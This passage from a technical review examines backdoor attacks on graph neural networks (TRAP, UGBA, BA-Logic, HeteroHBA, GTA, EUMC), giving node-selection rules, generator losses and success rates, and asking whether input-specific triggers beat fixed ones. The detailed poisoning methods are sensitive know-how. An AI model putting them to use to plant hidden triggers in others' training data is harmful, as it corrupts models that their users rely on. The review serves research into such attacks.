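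On PROTEINS, a dataset of 1,113 graphs that represent protein molecules, a GCN trained on TRAP's poisoned set assigned 77.8% of triggered graphs to the target class. Clean accuracy fell by 2.2 percentage points. The ASR was 41.4% with GTA's subgraphs and 33.3% with one fixed subgraph, though GTA was designed for a different setting, in which the attacker controls the model. The team did not report how a clean model classifies the triggered graphs. TRAP picks edge changes that push a cleanly trained surrogate toward the target class, so some of the 77.8% might have been assigned to that class even without a backdoor.

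A budget of five edge changes alters a small graph proportionally more than a large one. Graphs in the Fingerprint dataset average 7.6 edges, so five changes equal about two-thirds of the edge count. Graphs in WinMal, which record the function calls of Windows programs, average 1,849 edges, so five changes equal about 0.3%. The ASR against a GCN was still similar, at 72.4% on Fingerprint and 75.9% on WinMal. With a single change, the ASR on Fingerprint was only about 30%.

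TRAP computes a score for every pair of nodes, which is practical for a molecule but not for OGB-arxiv, which has more than 14 billion pairs. The attacker must also be able to rewire existing nodes, which in a social network would mean controlling other people's accounts. Dai and colleagues raise both objections to attacks that rewire graphs. Their attack, UGBA, adds new nodes instead, as a spammer might connect a few fake accounts to a real one.

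### UGBA: choosing which nodes to poison

UGBA attacks node classification in the inductive setting. The attacker can see the training graph and its labels but does not know which model the victim will train. The attacker first chooses the nodes to poison and then trains the generator, because optimizing the two together would take a lot of computation.

The choice of which nodes to poison matters because some nodes represent many others. If the victim's model learns to give the target label to a typical node with a trigger, it will probably do the same for similar nodes. A random selection may use up much of the limited number of poisoned nodes on near-duplicates. UGBA therefore selects nodes that are typical of their surroundings but different from one another.

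The attacker trains a GCN on the clean labels, which gives each node an embedding and a predicted class. For every class except the target, the attacker groups the embeddings of the unlabeled nodes with K-means, an algorithm that places $K$ centers among the points and assigns each point to its nearest center. Each node then receives the score

$$m(v_i) = \|h_i - h_c\|_2 + \lambda \cdot \deg(v_i)$$

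where $h_i$ is the node's embedding, $h_c$ is the center of its cluster, $\deg(v_i)$ is its number of neighbors, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. A node close to the center is typical. A node with many neighbors is risky, because a wrong label on it can disturb the predictions for all of them and lower the model's clean accuracy.

Both considerations favor a low score, yet Dai and colleagues write that they select the nodes with the highest scores, both in the text and in their description of the algorithm. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a node at distance 0.2 with 3 neighbors scores 0.5, and a node at distance 2 with 50 neighbors scores 7. The highest-score rule would pick the second node, which is both atypical and risky. The formula makes sense only if the attacker picks the lowest scores, so the wording is probably a slip. The repository for *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph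 Neural Networks* includes the nodes selected for each dataset, so readers can recompute the scores to check which rule produced them.

The attacker takes the same number of nodes from each cluster. With $C$ classes, $K$ clusters per class and a budget of $\Delta_P$ nodes, that number is $\Delta_P / ((C-1)K)$. For seven classes, two clusters per class and a budget of 24, it is 24/12, or two nodes per cluster. The attacker then gives the target label to the selected nodes, which were unlabeled. Dai and colleagues suggest that this can be easy on a social network that collects its labels from user reports.

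Their ablation test, which removes one part of an attack to measure its contribution, supports the selection method. On Pubmed and OGB-arxiv, choosing the nodes at random lowered the ASR and made it vary more between runs.

### UGBA: training the generator

The generator is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network without any graph operations. It takes the features $x_i$ of one node and computes

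$$h_i^m = \text{MLP}(x_i), \qquad X_i^g = W_f h_i^m, \qquad A_i^g = W_a h_i^m$$

Here $X_i^g$ contains the features of the trigger's nodes, $A_i^g$ contains a score for each possible edge among them, and $W_f$ and $W_a$ are trained matrices. Nodes in OGB-arxiv have 128 features, so a three-node trigger requires 384 feature values and a 3 × 3 matrix of edge scores. The attacker converts the scores to zeros and ones, but the gradients still use the continuous scores. An additional edge links the trigger to the node.

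UGBA's generator takes only a node's features as input, so two nodes with identical features get identical triggers even if their neighborhoods differ. GTA's generator also uses the part of the graph around the trigger's location.

Let $\tilde v_i$ be node $v_i$ with its trigger attached. The surrogate, a two-layer GCN $f_s$, trains on the poisoned graph as the victim would:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \sum_{v_i \in V_L} \ell\big(f_s(v_i), y_i\big) + \sum_{v_i \in V_P} \ell\big(f_s(\tilde v_i), y_t\big)$$

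The first sum covers the nodes that already had labels, $V_L$, and the second covers the poisoned nodes, $V_P$. The generator has a different loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_g = \sum_{v_i \in V} \ell\big(f_s(\tilde v_i), y_t\big)$$

This sum runs over every node $v_i$ in the training graph, not just the poisoned ones. The attacker does not know which nodes will join the graph later, so the attacker trains the generator on all available nodes. The full objective also includes a weighted penalty for trigger edges between dissimilar nodes.

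The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with random weights for the surrogate and the generator.
2. Update the surrogate with five steps of gradient descent on $\mathcal{L}_s$, keeping the generator fixed.
3. Update the generator with one step on $\mathcal{L}_g$ plus the similarity penalty, keeping the surrogate fixed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.
5. Generate a trigger for each poisoned node, attach it, and release the graph.

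The attacker keeps the generator and discards the surrogate. Attacking a new node then takes 0.0017 seconds on average.

This is the same kind of bilevel problem as GTA's, but the generator uses a simpler, first-order update that treats the surrogate as a constant. It leaves out the indirect effect that GTA's look-ahead step estimates, which is how changing the triggers changes the model trained on them. The omission matters here because the surrogate does train on the triggers. Each update makes the triggers better at fooling the current surrogate, which then adjusts to them over its next five steps.

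The simpler update keeps the attack cheap. Each repetition of steps 2 and 3 takes a number of operations proportional to

$$(N+1)\, h\, d\, |V|$$

where $N$ is the number of surrogate steps, $h$ the size of the embeddings, $d$ the average number of neighbors and $|V|$ the number of nodes. For a given average number of neighbors, the cost therefore grows linearly with the graph. Dai and colleagues ran 200 epochs on one A6000 graphics card. Training took 18.3 seconds on Flickr, which has 89,250 nodes, and 41.8 seconds on OGB-arxiv. GTA took 18.1 and 37.7 seconds.

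In the main test on OGB-arxiv, the attacker poisoned 160 nodes with triggers of up to three nodes and had no access to 20% of the original nodes. Half of these hidden nodes were used to measure the attack success rate (ASR), and the other half to measure clean accuracy. Averaged over three victim architectures with five runs each, the ASR was 96.6%, compared with 75.0% for GTA with the same budget. Clean accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on the clean graph. GTA chose its poisoned nodes at random, so the gap in ASR reflects the selection method as well as the generator. In a separate test without defenses, the ASR was 83.0% with one-node triggers and 98.9% with two-node triggers.

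### BA-Logic: leaving the labels alone

UGBA needs wrong labels in the training data. Xia, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task* that simple filtering can catch such obviously incorrect examples. In addition, experts in many organizations assign the labels and store them where an outsider cannot change them. A clean-label attacker therefore attaches triggers only to training nodes that already belong to the target class.

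A model has little reason to learn the trigger when the attacker cannot change labels. If an attacker mislabels a fraudulent account "honest", the trigger helps the model predict that label because the account's own features point to a different class, but a truly honest account's features and neighbors are already enough. Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026) tested this in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks for Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* by restricting older attacks to target-class nodes. On Pubmed, a citation network, increasing the number of poisoned nodes from 100 to 300 barely helped. UGBA's ASR rose from 71.1% to 71.5%, and GTA's stayed between 38% and 39%.

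They then used an explanation method to find the nodes that mattered most to the model's predictions for poisoned nodes. On Cora, a smaller citation network, trigger nodes made up 42.4% of the top three for UGBA and 21.0% for GTA, so the predictions depended mostly on clean neighbors.

Zhang, Ma and Dai also derive an upper bound on the chance that a triggered node $v_i$ receives the target label:

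$$P\big(f(v_i) = y_t\big) \le 2d \cdot \exp\!\left(-\frac{\deg(v_i)\,(1-\gamma)^2\,\|\mu_{y_t} - \mu_{y_i}\|_2^2}{2dS^2}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $\gamma$ is the share of the important nodes that belong to the trigger, $\mu_{y_t}$ and $\mu_{y_i}$ are the average features of the target class and of the node's own class, and $S$ is the largest size a feature can have. The bound rises with $\gamma$, which fits the paper's explanation, but a higher upper bound does not guarantee more success. The bound is also loose. Pubmed has 500 features, so the first factor is 1,000. Unless the exponential is below 0.001, the bound exceeds 1 and excludes nothing. The experiments are better evidence for the explanation than the theorem.

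Their attack, BA-Logic, addresses the problem in two ways. The first is the choice of nodes. The attacker trains a clean GCN and selects the target-class nodes about which it is least certain, using the score

$$U(v_i) = \big(1 - p(y_t \mid v_i)\big) - \sum_{j} p(y_j \mid v_i)\log p(y_j \mid v_i)$$

The first term is high when the model gives the target class a low probability. The second is the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes. With three classes and the target class listed first, a node with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 scores 0.49, while a node with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 scores 1.69. The attacker prefers the second node because it is an unusual member of its class, so its own features compete less with the trigger.

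The second change is to the generator's loss. The generator is again an MLP that takes a node's features and outputs a trigger, but BA-Logic also trains it to make the trigger important to the prediction. The importance $S(v_j)$ of a node $v_j$ is the length of the gradient of the target-class score with respect to that node's features. It measures how strongly the score would react to a small change in them. Standard explanation methods need a separate optimization for each prediction, whereas this measure needs only a gradient. The additional loss is

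$$\mathcal{L}_A = \sum_{v_i \in V} \max\Big(0,\; T - \Big(\sum_{v_g \in g_i} S(v_g) - \sum_{v_c \in N(v_i)} S(v_c)\Big)\Big)$$

The first inner sum is the total importance of the trigger's nodes, and the second is the total importance of the clean nodes that influence the prediction. Suppose these totals are 0.5 and 0.8 and the margin $T$ is 0.2. The trigger is 0.3 behind, so the loss is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. If training raises the trigger's total to 1.0 and the clean total stays the same, the trigger is ahead by 0.2, the full margin, and the loss is zero. Without this cutoff at zero, the generator could keep lowering the loss by making the gradients ever larger, which would damage the model.

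The rest of the loop follows UGBA, with several surrogate steps for each first-order generator step. The surrogate now trains on the poisoned nodes with their true labels.

In the main experiments, Zhang, Ma and Dai hid half of the nodes during training and used half of those to measure the ASR. On OGB-arxiv, with GCNs as both surrogate and victim, BA-Logic's ASR averaged 98.0% over five runs, while the adapted UGBA reached 69.7%. BA-Logic's clean accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 66.6% for a clean model. UGBA normally selects nodes from outside the target class, so the adaptation must have changed its selection method too, which may explain part of the ASR gap. In the ablation, a more direct test, removing the importance loss reduced BA-Logic's ASR by a large margin on Pubmed and OGB-arxiv.

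### HeteroHBA: graphs with several types of node

All the attacks so far assume that every node has the same kind of features and can connect to any other. Many real graphs are heterogeneous, meaning they have several types of nodes or edges. DBLP, a database of computer science publications, has authors, papers, terms and conferences, and a model might predict each author's research area. A trigger for such a graph has to fit these types. An attacker who adds a fake paper, for instance, must decide what features to give it and which terms and conferences to connect it to.

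*Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025) introduced HGBA, which builds triggers from particular relations between nodes. In *HeteroHBA*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe those triggers as static and train a generator to replace them. The generator adapts both the new node's features and its connections to the node under attack.

To narrow down the possible connections, the attacker first collects the terms and conferences that authors in the target class reach through their papers. The attacker then keeps as candidates the ones that most affect the correct predictions of a surrogate model trained on the clean graph. The new node's number of connections to each node type is the 90th percentile among real nodes of its kind, so it does not stand out as a hub. For example, if 90% of papers had 12 terms or fewer, the fake paper would have 12.

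The generator then uses an MLP to turn the features of the node under attack into features for the new node, and rescales them to have the same mean and standard deviation as those of real nodes. For example, a generated value of 5 in a batch with mean 3 and standard deviation 2 is one standard deviation above the mean. If the real nodes have mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.1, the rescaled value is 0.5.

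An attention mechanism chooses the new node's connections by comparing each candidate with a vector that combines the features of the node under attack, the features of the new node, and random noise. The new node connects to the candidates with the highest scores. The surrogate and generator train in alternation, as in UGBA. The attacker then trains one more linear layer to bring the distribution of generated features closer to that of real ones.

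This kind of generator can end up giving every trigger the same connections. Gao and colleagues try to prevent this by hiding some candidates at random during training and penalizing pairs of triggers whose connections overlap too much. They also measure how much the connections vary between triggers, but some of that variation may come from the random noise rather than from the generator adapting to the node under attack.

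In the main comparison, the attacker poisoned 5% of the nodes that the model classifies. On DBLP, with an attention-based victim model called HAN, HeteroHBA had an ASR of 100% for each of the three target classes, while HGBA had ASRs of 8.4%, 75.2% and 4.4%. But on ACM, another publication dataset, HGBA reached 99.6% for one target class against a different victim model, while HeteroHBA reached 97.0%.

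Some of the printed accuracy figures cannot be right. Gao and colleagues report 79.1% accuracy for a clean SimpleHGN model on IMDB, a film dataset. For one target class, they report that the backdoored model was 24.7 percentage points more accurate, which would put it at 103.8%. The DBLP results don't have this problem. HAN's clean accuracy there drops by 0.5 to 3.8 points. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that defenses that alter a graph's edges can noticeably weaken the attack.

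## Do input-specific triggers beat fixed ones, and why?

HeteroHBA and HGBA differ in many ways besides whether the trigger changes from node to node, so the gap between their success rates is weak evidence about adaptiveness. Many published comparisons have the same problem because they compare an optimized, input-specific trigger with a random, fixed one, and either property could explain the result. A cleaner test optimizes both triggers and lets only one adapt. Xi and colleagues ran such a test for GTA, and the adaptive trigger had the higher attack success rate (ASR) in all five cases below, by 2.5 to 21.1 percentage points.

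### GTA against two optimized fixed triggers

The two fixed triggers are BL-I and BL-II. BL-I is a complete subgraph (every pair of nodes has an edge) whose nodes all share one optimized feature vector. BL-II also optimizes the edges and gives each node its own features. Apart from the trigger, BL-I, BL-II and GTA used the same settings. Triggers had six nodes in node classification and three in graph classification, where the attacker had 1% of the data from the user's task.

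| Task | BL-I | BL-II | GTA | Gain, BL-I to BL-II | Gain, BL-II to GTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS to Toxicant | 80.2% | 85.5% | 99.8% | 5.3 | 14.3 |
| Toxicant to AIDS | 89.4% | 95.5% | 98.0% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| WinMal | 87.2% | 94.4% | 100% | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Bitcoin (nodes) | 52.1% | 68.6% | 89.7% | 16.5 | 21.1 |
| Facebook (nodes) | 42.6% | 59.6% | 69.1% | 17.0 | 9.5 |

AIDS and Toxicant are collections of molecules. "AIDS to Toxicant" means the developers pretrained the model on AIDS and the user applies it to Toxicant.

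The last two columns split GTA's lead over BL-I into the gain from a richer fixed trigger (BL-II) and the further gain from adapting the trigger to each input. The first gain is larger in three of the five rows. On Facebook, for example, it makes up 17.0 of the 26.5 points. An attacker can therefore get much of the benefit without a generator, by optimizing one pattern more thoroughly.

GTA achieved its lead with little loss of clean accuracy. On Facebook, accuracy dropped 2.4 points with GTA and 2.9 with BL-II. BL-II did slightly better on the two molecule tasks, with drops of 0.0 and 1.3 points against GTA's 0.4 and 1.4. Xi and colleagues suspected that a more flexible trigger needs more data to preserve the model's clean behavior. When they gave the attacker 5% of the data, GTA's drops fell to 0.0 and 0.2 points, no worse than BL-II's.

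The smallest gap in the table, 2.5 points on AIDS, may be due to chance. The test used about 300 triggered graphs, so the gap amounts to seven or eight graphs, and Xi and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated runs, which can be large. In *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang and Dai (2024) ran GTA five times as a data-poisoning attack on Flickr, and its ASR against a graph attention network averaged 66.2%, plus or minus 34.9 points. The 14.3-point gap on Toxicant is much harder to attribute to chance, since it amounts to roughly 220 of 1,550 graphs.

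### Small triggers and small budgets

Xi and colleagues also varied the number of nodes in the trigger. In graph classification, the ASR of all three attacks rose as the trigger grew from two nodes to six. The fixed triggers gained the most, so GTA's lead was largest when the trigger was small. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, because GTA was already near 100% on several tasks. Larger triggers also reduced clean accuracy, though by less than 3.6 points. Xi and colleagues suggest this is because the model has to devote more of its capacity to recognizing a larger pattern.

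In node classification, by contrast, the ASR first rose and then fell slightly as triggers grew from 3 nodes to 15. A larger trigger has more influence, but it also reaches more nodes, and the attack counts as fully successful only if all of them receive the target label. Which effect is stronger depends on how many features the attacker may change. On Bitcoin, enlarging the trigger could lower the ASR when the attacker could alter only 1% of a node's features, but raised it when the limit was 50%.

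In data poisoning, the number of poisoned nodes also matters. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* produced the earlier GTA results on OGB-arxiv, with 80 and 2,400 poisoned nodes, and the same test included two versions of the random fixed trigger, SBA-Samp and SBA-Gen. All triggers had at most three nodes, and the victim model was GraphSAGE, a standard GNN.

| Poisoned nodes | SBA-Samp | SBA-Gen | GTA |
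|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.06% | 0.08% | 37.4% |
| 240 | 1.7% | 18.1% | 62.4% |
| 400 | 10.8% | 32.1% | 72.4% |
| 800 | 34.5% | 54.3% | 82.7% |
| 2,400 | 75.5% | 85.9% | 94.8% |

With 400 poisoned nodes, GTA did almost as well as SBA-Samp did with 2,400. GTA's lead over the random triggers narrows as the budget grows, from 44 points over SBA-Gen at 240 nodes to 9 at 2,400.

The SBA figures in the last row are uncertain. Dai and colleagues report the 2,400-node attack again in their next table, as the undefended case in a test of defenses. There, SBA-Samp is at 61.0% and SBA-Gen at 70.8%, while GTA is still at 94.8%. They describe the other settings as unchanged and do not explain the difference. With the lower figures, GTA leads SBA-Gen by 24 points instead of 9.

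This test mixes two properties, because GTA's triggers are both optimized and adaptive, while the SBA triggers are neither. An optimized fixed trigger like BL-II might have scored anywhere between them, but the test did not include one. Dai and colleagues' main comparison has the same limitation. On four datasets, its random triggers had ASRs of 0% to 43%, and GTA had 75% to 90%.

### Variation without optimization

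*Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) varied the trigger without optimizing it in its Twitter experiment. Using a new random subgraph as the trigger for each graph worked no better than using the same one for all of them, so variety alone does not produce GTA's advantage. Clean accuracy was also nearly the same, at 66% and 67%.

However, this experiment is weak evidence about how well a GNN learns triggers that have little in common. With the default settings, a trigger on Twitter has 13 nodes and about 62 of the 78 possible edges, so the triggers differed mainly in which 16 or so edges were missing.

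Research on images suggests that a backdoor is harder to learn when its trigger actually varies from input to input. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) compared ISSBA and WaNet, two attacks that alter each image differently, with versions that apply the same alteration to every image. On ImageNet, the uniform versions had a higher ASR at every poisoning rate tested. The paper supports this with a theorem based on the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that simplifies the analysis of neural network training. Under the theorem's assumptions, the model assigns triggered inputs to the target class more confidently when they all carry the same trigger.

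If the image results carry over to graphs, an adaptive trigger starts at a disadvantage in data poisoning because it doesn't repeat the same pattern in every poisoned example. The gain from fitting each input has to outweigh that loss. In the budget test it clearly did, even with 80 poisoned nodes, which gave the model few examples from which to learn what the triggers had in common. But that test compared GTA with random patterns, and an optimized fixed trigger would have been harder to beat.

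### More triggers to choose from

Xi and colleagues attribute part of GTA's advantage to a larger search space. For a model that stays the same, the argument is simple arithmetic. Let $\ell(x_i + \Delta)$ be the attack loss when input $x_i$ carries trigger $\Delta$. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\Delta}\, \ell(x_i + \Delta) \;\le\; \min_{\Delta}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i + \Delta)$$

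Choosing the best trigger for each input can give the attacker a lower average loss than using one trigger for all inputs. Suppose trigger A has a loss of 0.1 on one graph and 0.9 on another, and trigger B has losses of 0.8 and 0.2 on the same graphs. Either one averages 0.5 as a fixed trigger. An attacker who uses A on the first graph and B on the second gets an average of 0.15.

A real generator cannot pick freely for each input, because it has to follow one learned rule. GTA's rule does include BL-I as a special case. With the denominator multiplied out, its cosine condition for an edge is

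$$z_i^\top W_c^\top W_c z_j \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|W_c z_i\|\,\|W_c z_j\|$$

If every entry of $W_c$ is zero, both sides are zero and every pair gets an edge. If every entry of $W_f$ is also zero, each node has the features $\sigma(b_f)$, whatever the input. The result is a complete subgraph whose nodes share one feature vector, which is BL-I. With perfect optimization, GTA would therefore do at least as well as BL-I on the attacker's own data.

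Unlike BL-I, BL-II is not a special case of GTA. Its trigger nodes have features that differ from one another but stay the same from graph to graph. GTA generally cannot produce such features, because it computes each node's features from an encoding that changes with the graph. GTA's lead over BL-II is therefore more informative than its lead over BL-I, since it does not follow mathematically from having more options.

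The trigger-size results fit this explanation. A three-node trigger has only four possible shapes (no edges, one, two or three), while a six-node trigger has 156. A larger fixed trigger therefore gives the attacker more to optimize, which can partly make up for not adapting to each input. GTA's weak dependence on trigger size then looks like a consequence of its flexibility rather than a separate cause of its success.

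The gap between GTA and BL-II on AIDS was small because BL-II left little room for improvement, not because GTA lacked data. A flexible rule could also overfit when the attacker has little data, and 1% of the data is only 20 graphs for AIDS, compared with 103 for Toxicant. But raising the share to 5% gave the attacker 100 AIDS graphs, and the gap barely changed, from 2.5 to 2.8 points, with BL-II at 97.2% and GTA at 100%.

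### Fitting the trigger to its surroundings

A second reason to adapt triggers is that the same trigger can affect different nodes differently. Suppose a GNN averages a node's single feature with that of an attached trigger node, and assigns the target label to embeddings near 5. If two nodes have features 2 and 6, a fixed trigger with feature 6 moves their embeddings to 4 and 6, and neither is close enough to get the target label. An adaptive attack can give the first node a trigger with feature 8 and the second a trigger with feature 4, which moves both embeddings to exactly 5.

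Generators may avoid the handicap from the image experiments because the model's final layers respond to embeddings, and a trigger that varies in the input can still produce consistent embeddings. Zhang and Dai's attack, DPGBA, trains for this directly with a loss that rewards the generator when any two triggered nodes have similar embeddings and when those embeddings resemble the target class. In their ablation on Pubmed and OGB-arxiv, removing this loss lowered the ASR.

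Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that a fixed trigger's surroundings affect how well it works. On Twitter, the ASR was 82% when they inserted the trigger at random nodes, 68% at the nodes with the most neighbors, 55% at those with the fewest, and 28% in a densely connected group. The dense group probably resembled the trigger already, so inserting it changed little. A generator could produce a different pattern there. On their other two datasets, however, location changed the ASR by no more than five points.

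Xi and colleagues make the stronger claim that GTA's margin is larger in node classification because those graphs are much larger and more complex, giving the trigger more local structure to adapt to. The margin over BL-I fits this pattern, but the margin over BL-II does not. GTA beat BL-II by 14.3 points on Toxicant, whose molecules average 19 atoms, and by only 9.5 on Facebook, a network of 12,539 pages. The contrast is sharper as a share of the cases where BL-II failed, since GTA eliminated nearly all of these failures on Toxicant and about a quarter of them on Facebook. This comparison doesn't support the claim, but it doesn't refute it either, because the node task is harder in other ways, since one trigger must change a whole neighborhood.

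UGBA is a better counterexample. Its generator does not use the edges around a node, yet UGBA outperformed GTA on all four of Dai and colleagues' datasets. Node selection explains part of that lead, but a generator evidently does not need to use the local structure to succeed.

### Are the features doing most of the work?

If local structure is unnecessary, the benefit may come mainly from adapting the features. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of GTA that optimizes only the trigger's edges. On AIDS, its ASR was 48% to 62%, depending on the victim model, while full GTA reached 99%. The paper concludes that changing the structure is not enough.

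Their own table contradicts that conclusion. In it, Zhang and colleagues' fixed subgraph, which ignores node features by Dong and colleagues' description, reached 98% to 100% on AIDS. Structure alone was enough when the pattern stayed the same. The edges-only version of GTA also lowered clean accuracy by 10 to 26 points, while the fixed subgraph lowered it by less than half a point. A model loses clean accuracy like this when it is trained on wrong labels but cannot find a reliable mark that distinguishes those examples. The result seems to match the image finding that varied patterns are harder to learn than a repeated one.

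The untrained edge generator in the public *GraphBackdoor* code is another possible cause, since that fault would most affect an attack that relies only on edges. However, Dong and colleagues may have used a different implementation.

GTA can work well elsewhere when it changes only edges. Xi and colleagues tested this on call graphs of Android apps, which average more than 5,700 nodes, and reached 97.2% ASR, compared with 100% when the attacker could also change features. The evidence that features matter is stronger for node classification. On Bitcoin, raising the share of features GTA could alter from 1% to 50% increased its ASR by 15%. *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network* (2022) reports nearly 100% success on Pubmed using trigger nodes with carefully designed features.

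### Unusual features as a shortcut

Zhang and Dai suggest that generators succeed by producing outliers. A model can easily learn to associate a label with a node whose features are far outside the normal range, so a generator trained only for attack success will learn to produce such nodes. When Zhang and Dai plotted the features of clean nodes and trigger nodes from Pubmed in two dimensions, the triggers from GTA and UGBA lay far from the clean data. UGBA's similarity constraint does not prevent this, because cosine similarity depends on the direction of the feature vectors and not on their length. The vectors (1, 2) and (10, 20) have a cosine similarity of 1, although one is ten times as long as the other.

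Two experiments with DPGBA support the idea that outliers help the attack. DPGBA trains its generator against a detector that tries to distinguish triggers from clean nodes, which forces the trigger features to look normal. With that constraint alone, the attack was less successful than GTA or UGBA, and Zhang and Dai had to add the embedding loss to compensate. On Flickr, giving the constraint more weight also reduced the attack success rate when the victim had no defense.

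However, triggers do not need to be outliers to work. With both components, DPGBA's normal-looking triggers had ASRs of 92.6% to 96.7% on four datasets without a defense, compared with 88.1% to 92.5% for GTA and 0% to 45% for the random fixed triggers. The random triggers also look normal, so their failure shows that normal features are not enough without optimization.

More importantly, an attacker can use the shortcut with a fixed trigger too, by optimizing one pattern until its features are extreme and attaching it everywhere. BL-I and BL-II both have optimized features, so unless Xi and colleagues restricted those features more tightly than GTA's, outliers cannot explain why GTA beat them. The shortcut explains part of the gap between optimized and random triggers, which is the gap in Dai and colleagues' budget test, but it explains little of the gap between adaptive and fixed triggers.

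### When a fixed trigger keeps up

In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the advantage almost disappears. They attacked three GNN types on three graph-classification datasets. Without a defense, the fixed subgraph had ASRs of 94.0% to 100%, and GTA had ASRs of 97.6% to 100%. GTA's ASR was higher in five of the nine pairings, tied in three and lower in one. The test sets held between 56 and 100 triggered graphs, so even the largest gap, 3.6 points on Fingerprint, was a difference of three graphs.

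These numbers are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. On PROTEINS, Yang, De Vel and colleagues had measured less than 42% for both a fixed subgraph and GTA, whereas Dong and colleagues report at least 98.2% for both on a version of the same dataset. The settings evidently matter far more here than whether the trigger is fixed or adaptive. Similarly, Xi and colleagues found that BL-II and GTA both reached 100% on AIDS with an off-the-shelf pretrained model when the attacker had 5% of the data.

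The gap stayed wide in Dong and colleagues' node-classification tests. A fixed trigger that alters some of the node's own features had ASRs of 40% to 84%, while GTA had 94% to 100%. But GTA attaches a whole subgraph, so the two attacks again differ in more than adaptiveness.

A direct test of adaptive triggers in data poisoning would replace UGBA's generator with a single optimized trigger and keep its selected nodes, budget and similarity penalty. The published ablations of UGBA and DPGBA keep the generator and remove other parts, such as the node selection or the feature constraints. The evidence that adaptive triggers beat a well-optimized fixed trigger therefore comes mostly from Xi and colleagues' experiments, in which the attacker supplies the model.

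Some recent designs adapt less than GTA does, or for a different reason. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (2025) attacks large GNNs pretrained for use on many kinds of graph. Its trigger is always a triangle whose three nodes have identical features, and a generator computes only those features for each target. The paper argues for adapting them mainly because a universal trigger clashes with its neighbors and is easier to find and remove. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) replaces the generator with a small set of learned triggers, arguing that existing generators are too shallow and depend too heavily on the features of individual nodes.

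## When does a shared or pooled trigger work better than a generator?

Researchers have mostly tested trigger generators under favorable conditions. The attacker has one target class, the victim trains the model with ordinary supervised learning, and the test takes place as soon as training ends. Three recent attacks each change one of these conditions and replace the generator with stored triggers that the attacker reuses. The stored triggers usually outperform the generators by a wide margin, but those generators were designed for the older conditions.

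### Several target classes

An attacker may want to choose the label when attacking, using one trigger to get an account classified as "honest" and another to get it classified as "fraudulent". Yang and colleagues list multi-target attacks from 2023 and 2024. *Krait* (2024), which attacks prompt-based models, notes that earlier one-to-many attacks covered only two or four labels. *BadImplant* (2026) extends the idea to graph classification.

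Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Attack by Yourself*, argue that generators are badly suited to this goal. Generators have a simple structure and few parameters, and they start with no knowledge of which subgraphs push a prediction toward which class. To test this, Li and colleagues extended UGBA by training several generators for the different target classes. Its average ASR on Flickr, a network of images with seven classes, fell steeply:

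| Target classes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGBA's ASR | 99.7% | 98.1% | 65.5% | 49.2% | 34.6% | 29.9% | 24.7% |

Multiplying each average by the number of classes gives about 196 or 197 points for two, three and four classes. Two generators that worked almost perfectly, with the rest almost never working, would produce this total, but Li and colleagues do not report the classes separately. More classes also mean fewer poisoned nodes for each. In the main seven-class test on Flickr, the attacker poisoned 300 nodes, or about 43 per class.

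### Building a pool from the graph itself

Li and colleagues' own attack, EUMC, takes its triggers from the graph under attack. The attacker picks random nodes and collects the nodes around each one, which gives hundreds of small subgraphs. The attacker then trains a GCN on the clean graph and attaches each subgraph $t$ in turn to all the nodes chosen for poisoning, $V_P$. The average change in the GCN's predictions is

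$$\text{APS}_t = \frac{1}{|V_P|}\sum_{v_i \in V_P}\big(p(v_i \text{ with } t) - p(v_i)\big)$$

where $p$ is the list of class probabilities. Suppose there are three classes and two nodes, and a subgraph changes their probabilities by (−0.4, 0.4, 0) and (−0.2, 0.3, −0.1). The average is (−0.3, 0.35, −0.05), so this subgraph pushes nodes toward the second class. The attacker keeps a subgraph if its largest entry exceeds 0.2 and assigns it to that class. The pool holds up to 40 of the strongest subgraphs per class, each with five nodes.

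To attack a node, the attacker picks the trigger for the desired class whose nodes have the highest total cosine similarity to the attacked node's features. The attacker then connects the attacked node to the most similar trigger node and to any others above a similarity threshold. On Flickr the threshold is 0.2, so a trigger whose nodes have similarities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 would get three connecting edges.

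The attacker also trains the pool much as UGBA trains its generator, but each update changes the triggers themselves. Each update assigns every node one random target class, so the amount of computation does not grow with the number of classes. Training on OGB-arxiv took 117 seconds, compared with 99 for UGBA. Li and colleagues say that triggers taken from the graph preserve its feature distribution, but this training can move them away from it.

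### The pool against the generators

In the main test, every class in the dataset was a target. The table shows the ASR without a defense, averaged over target classes and three victim architectures. DPGBA is Zhang and Dai's attack, which uses a generator to produce triggers with normal-looking features.

| Dataset (classes) | No effect | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | EUMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pubmed (3) | 33.3% | 86.9% | 88.9% | 91.5% | 96.4% |
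| Bitcoin (3) | 33.3% | 79.2% | 76.4% | 80.1% | 90.6% |
| Facebook (4) | 25.0% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 86.6% | 91.7% |
| Cora (7) | 14.3% | 87.7% | 83.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Flickr (7) | 14.3% | 93.1% | 24.6% | 53.5% | 90.4% |
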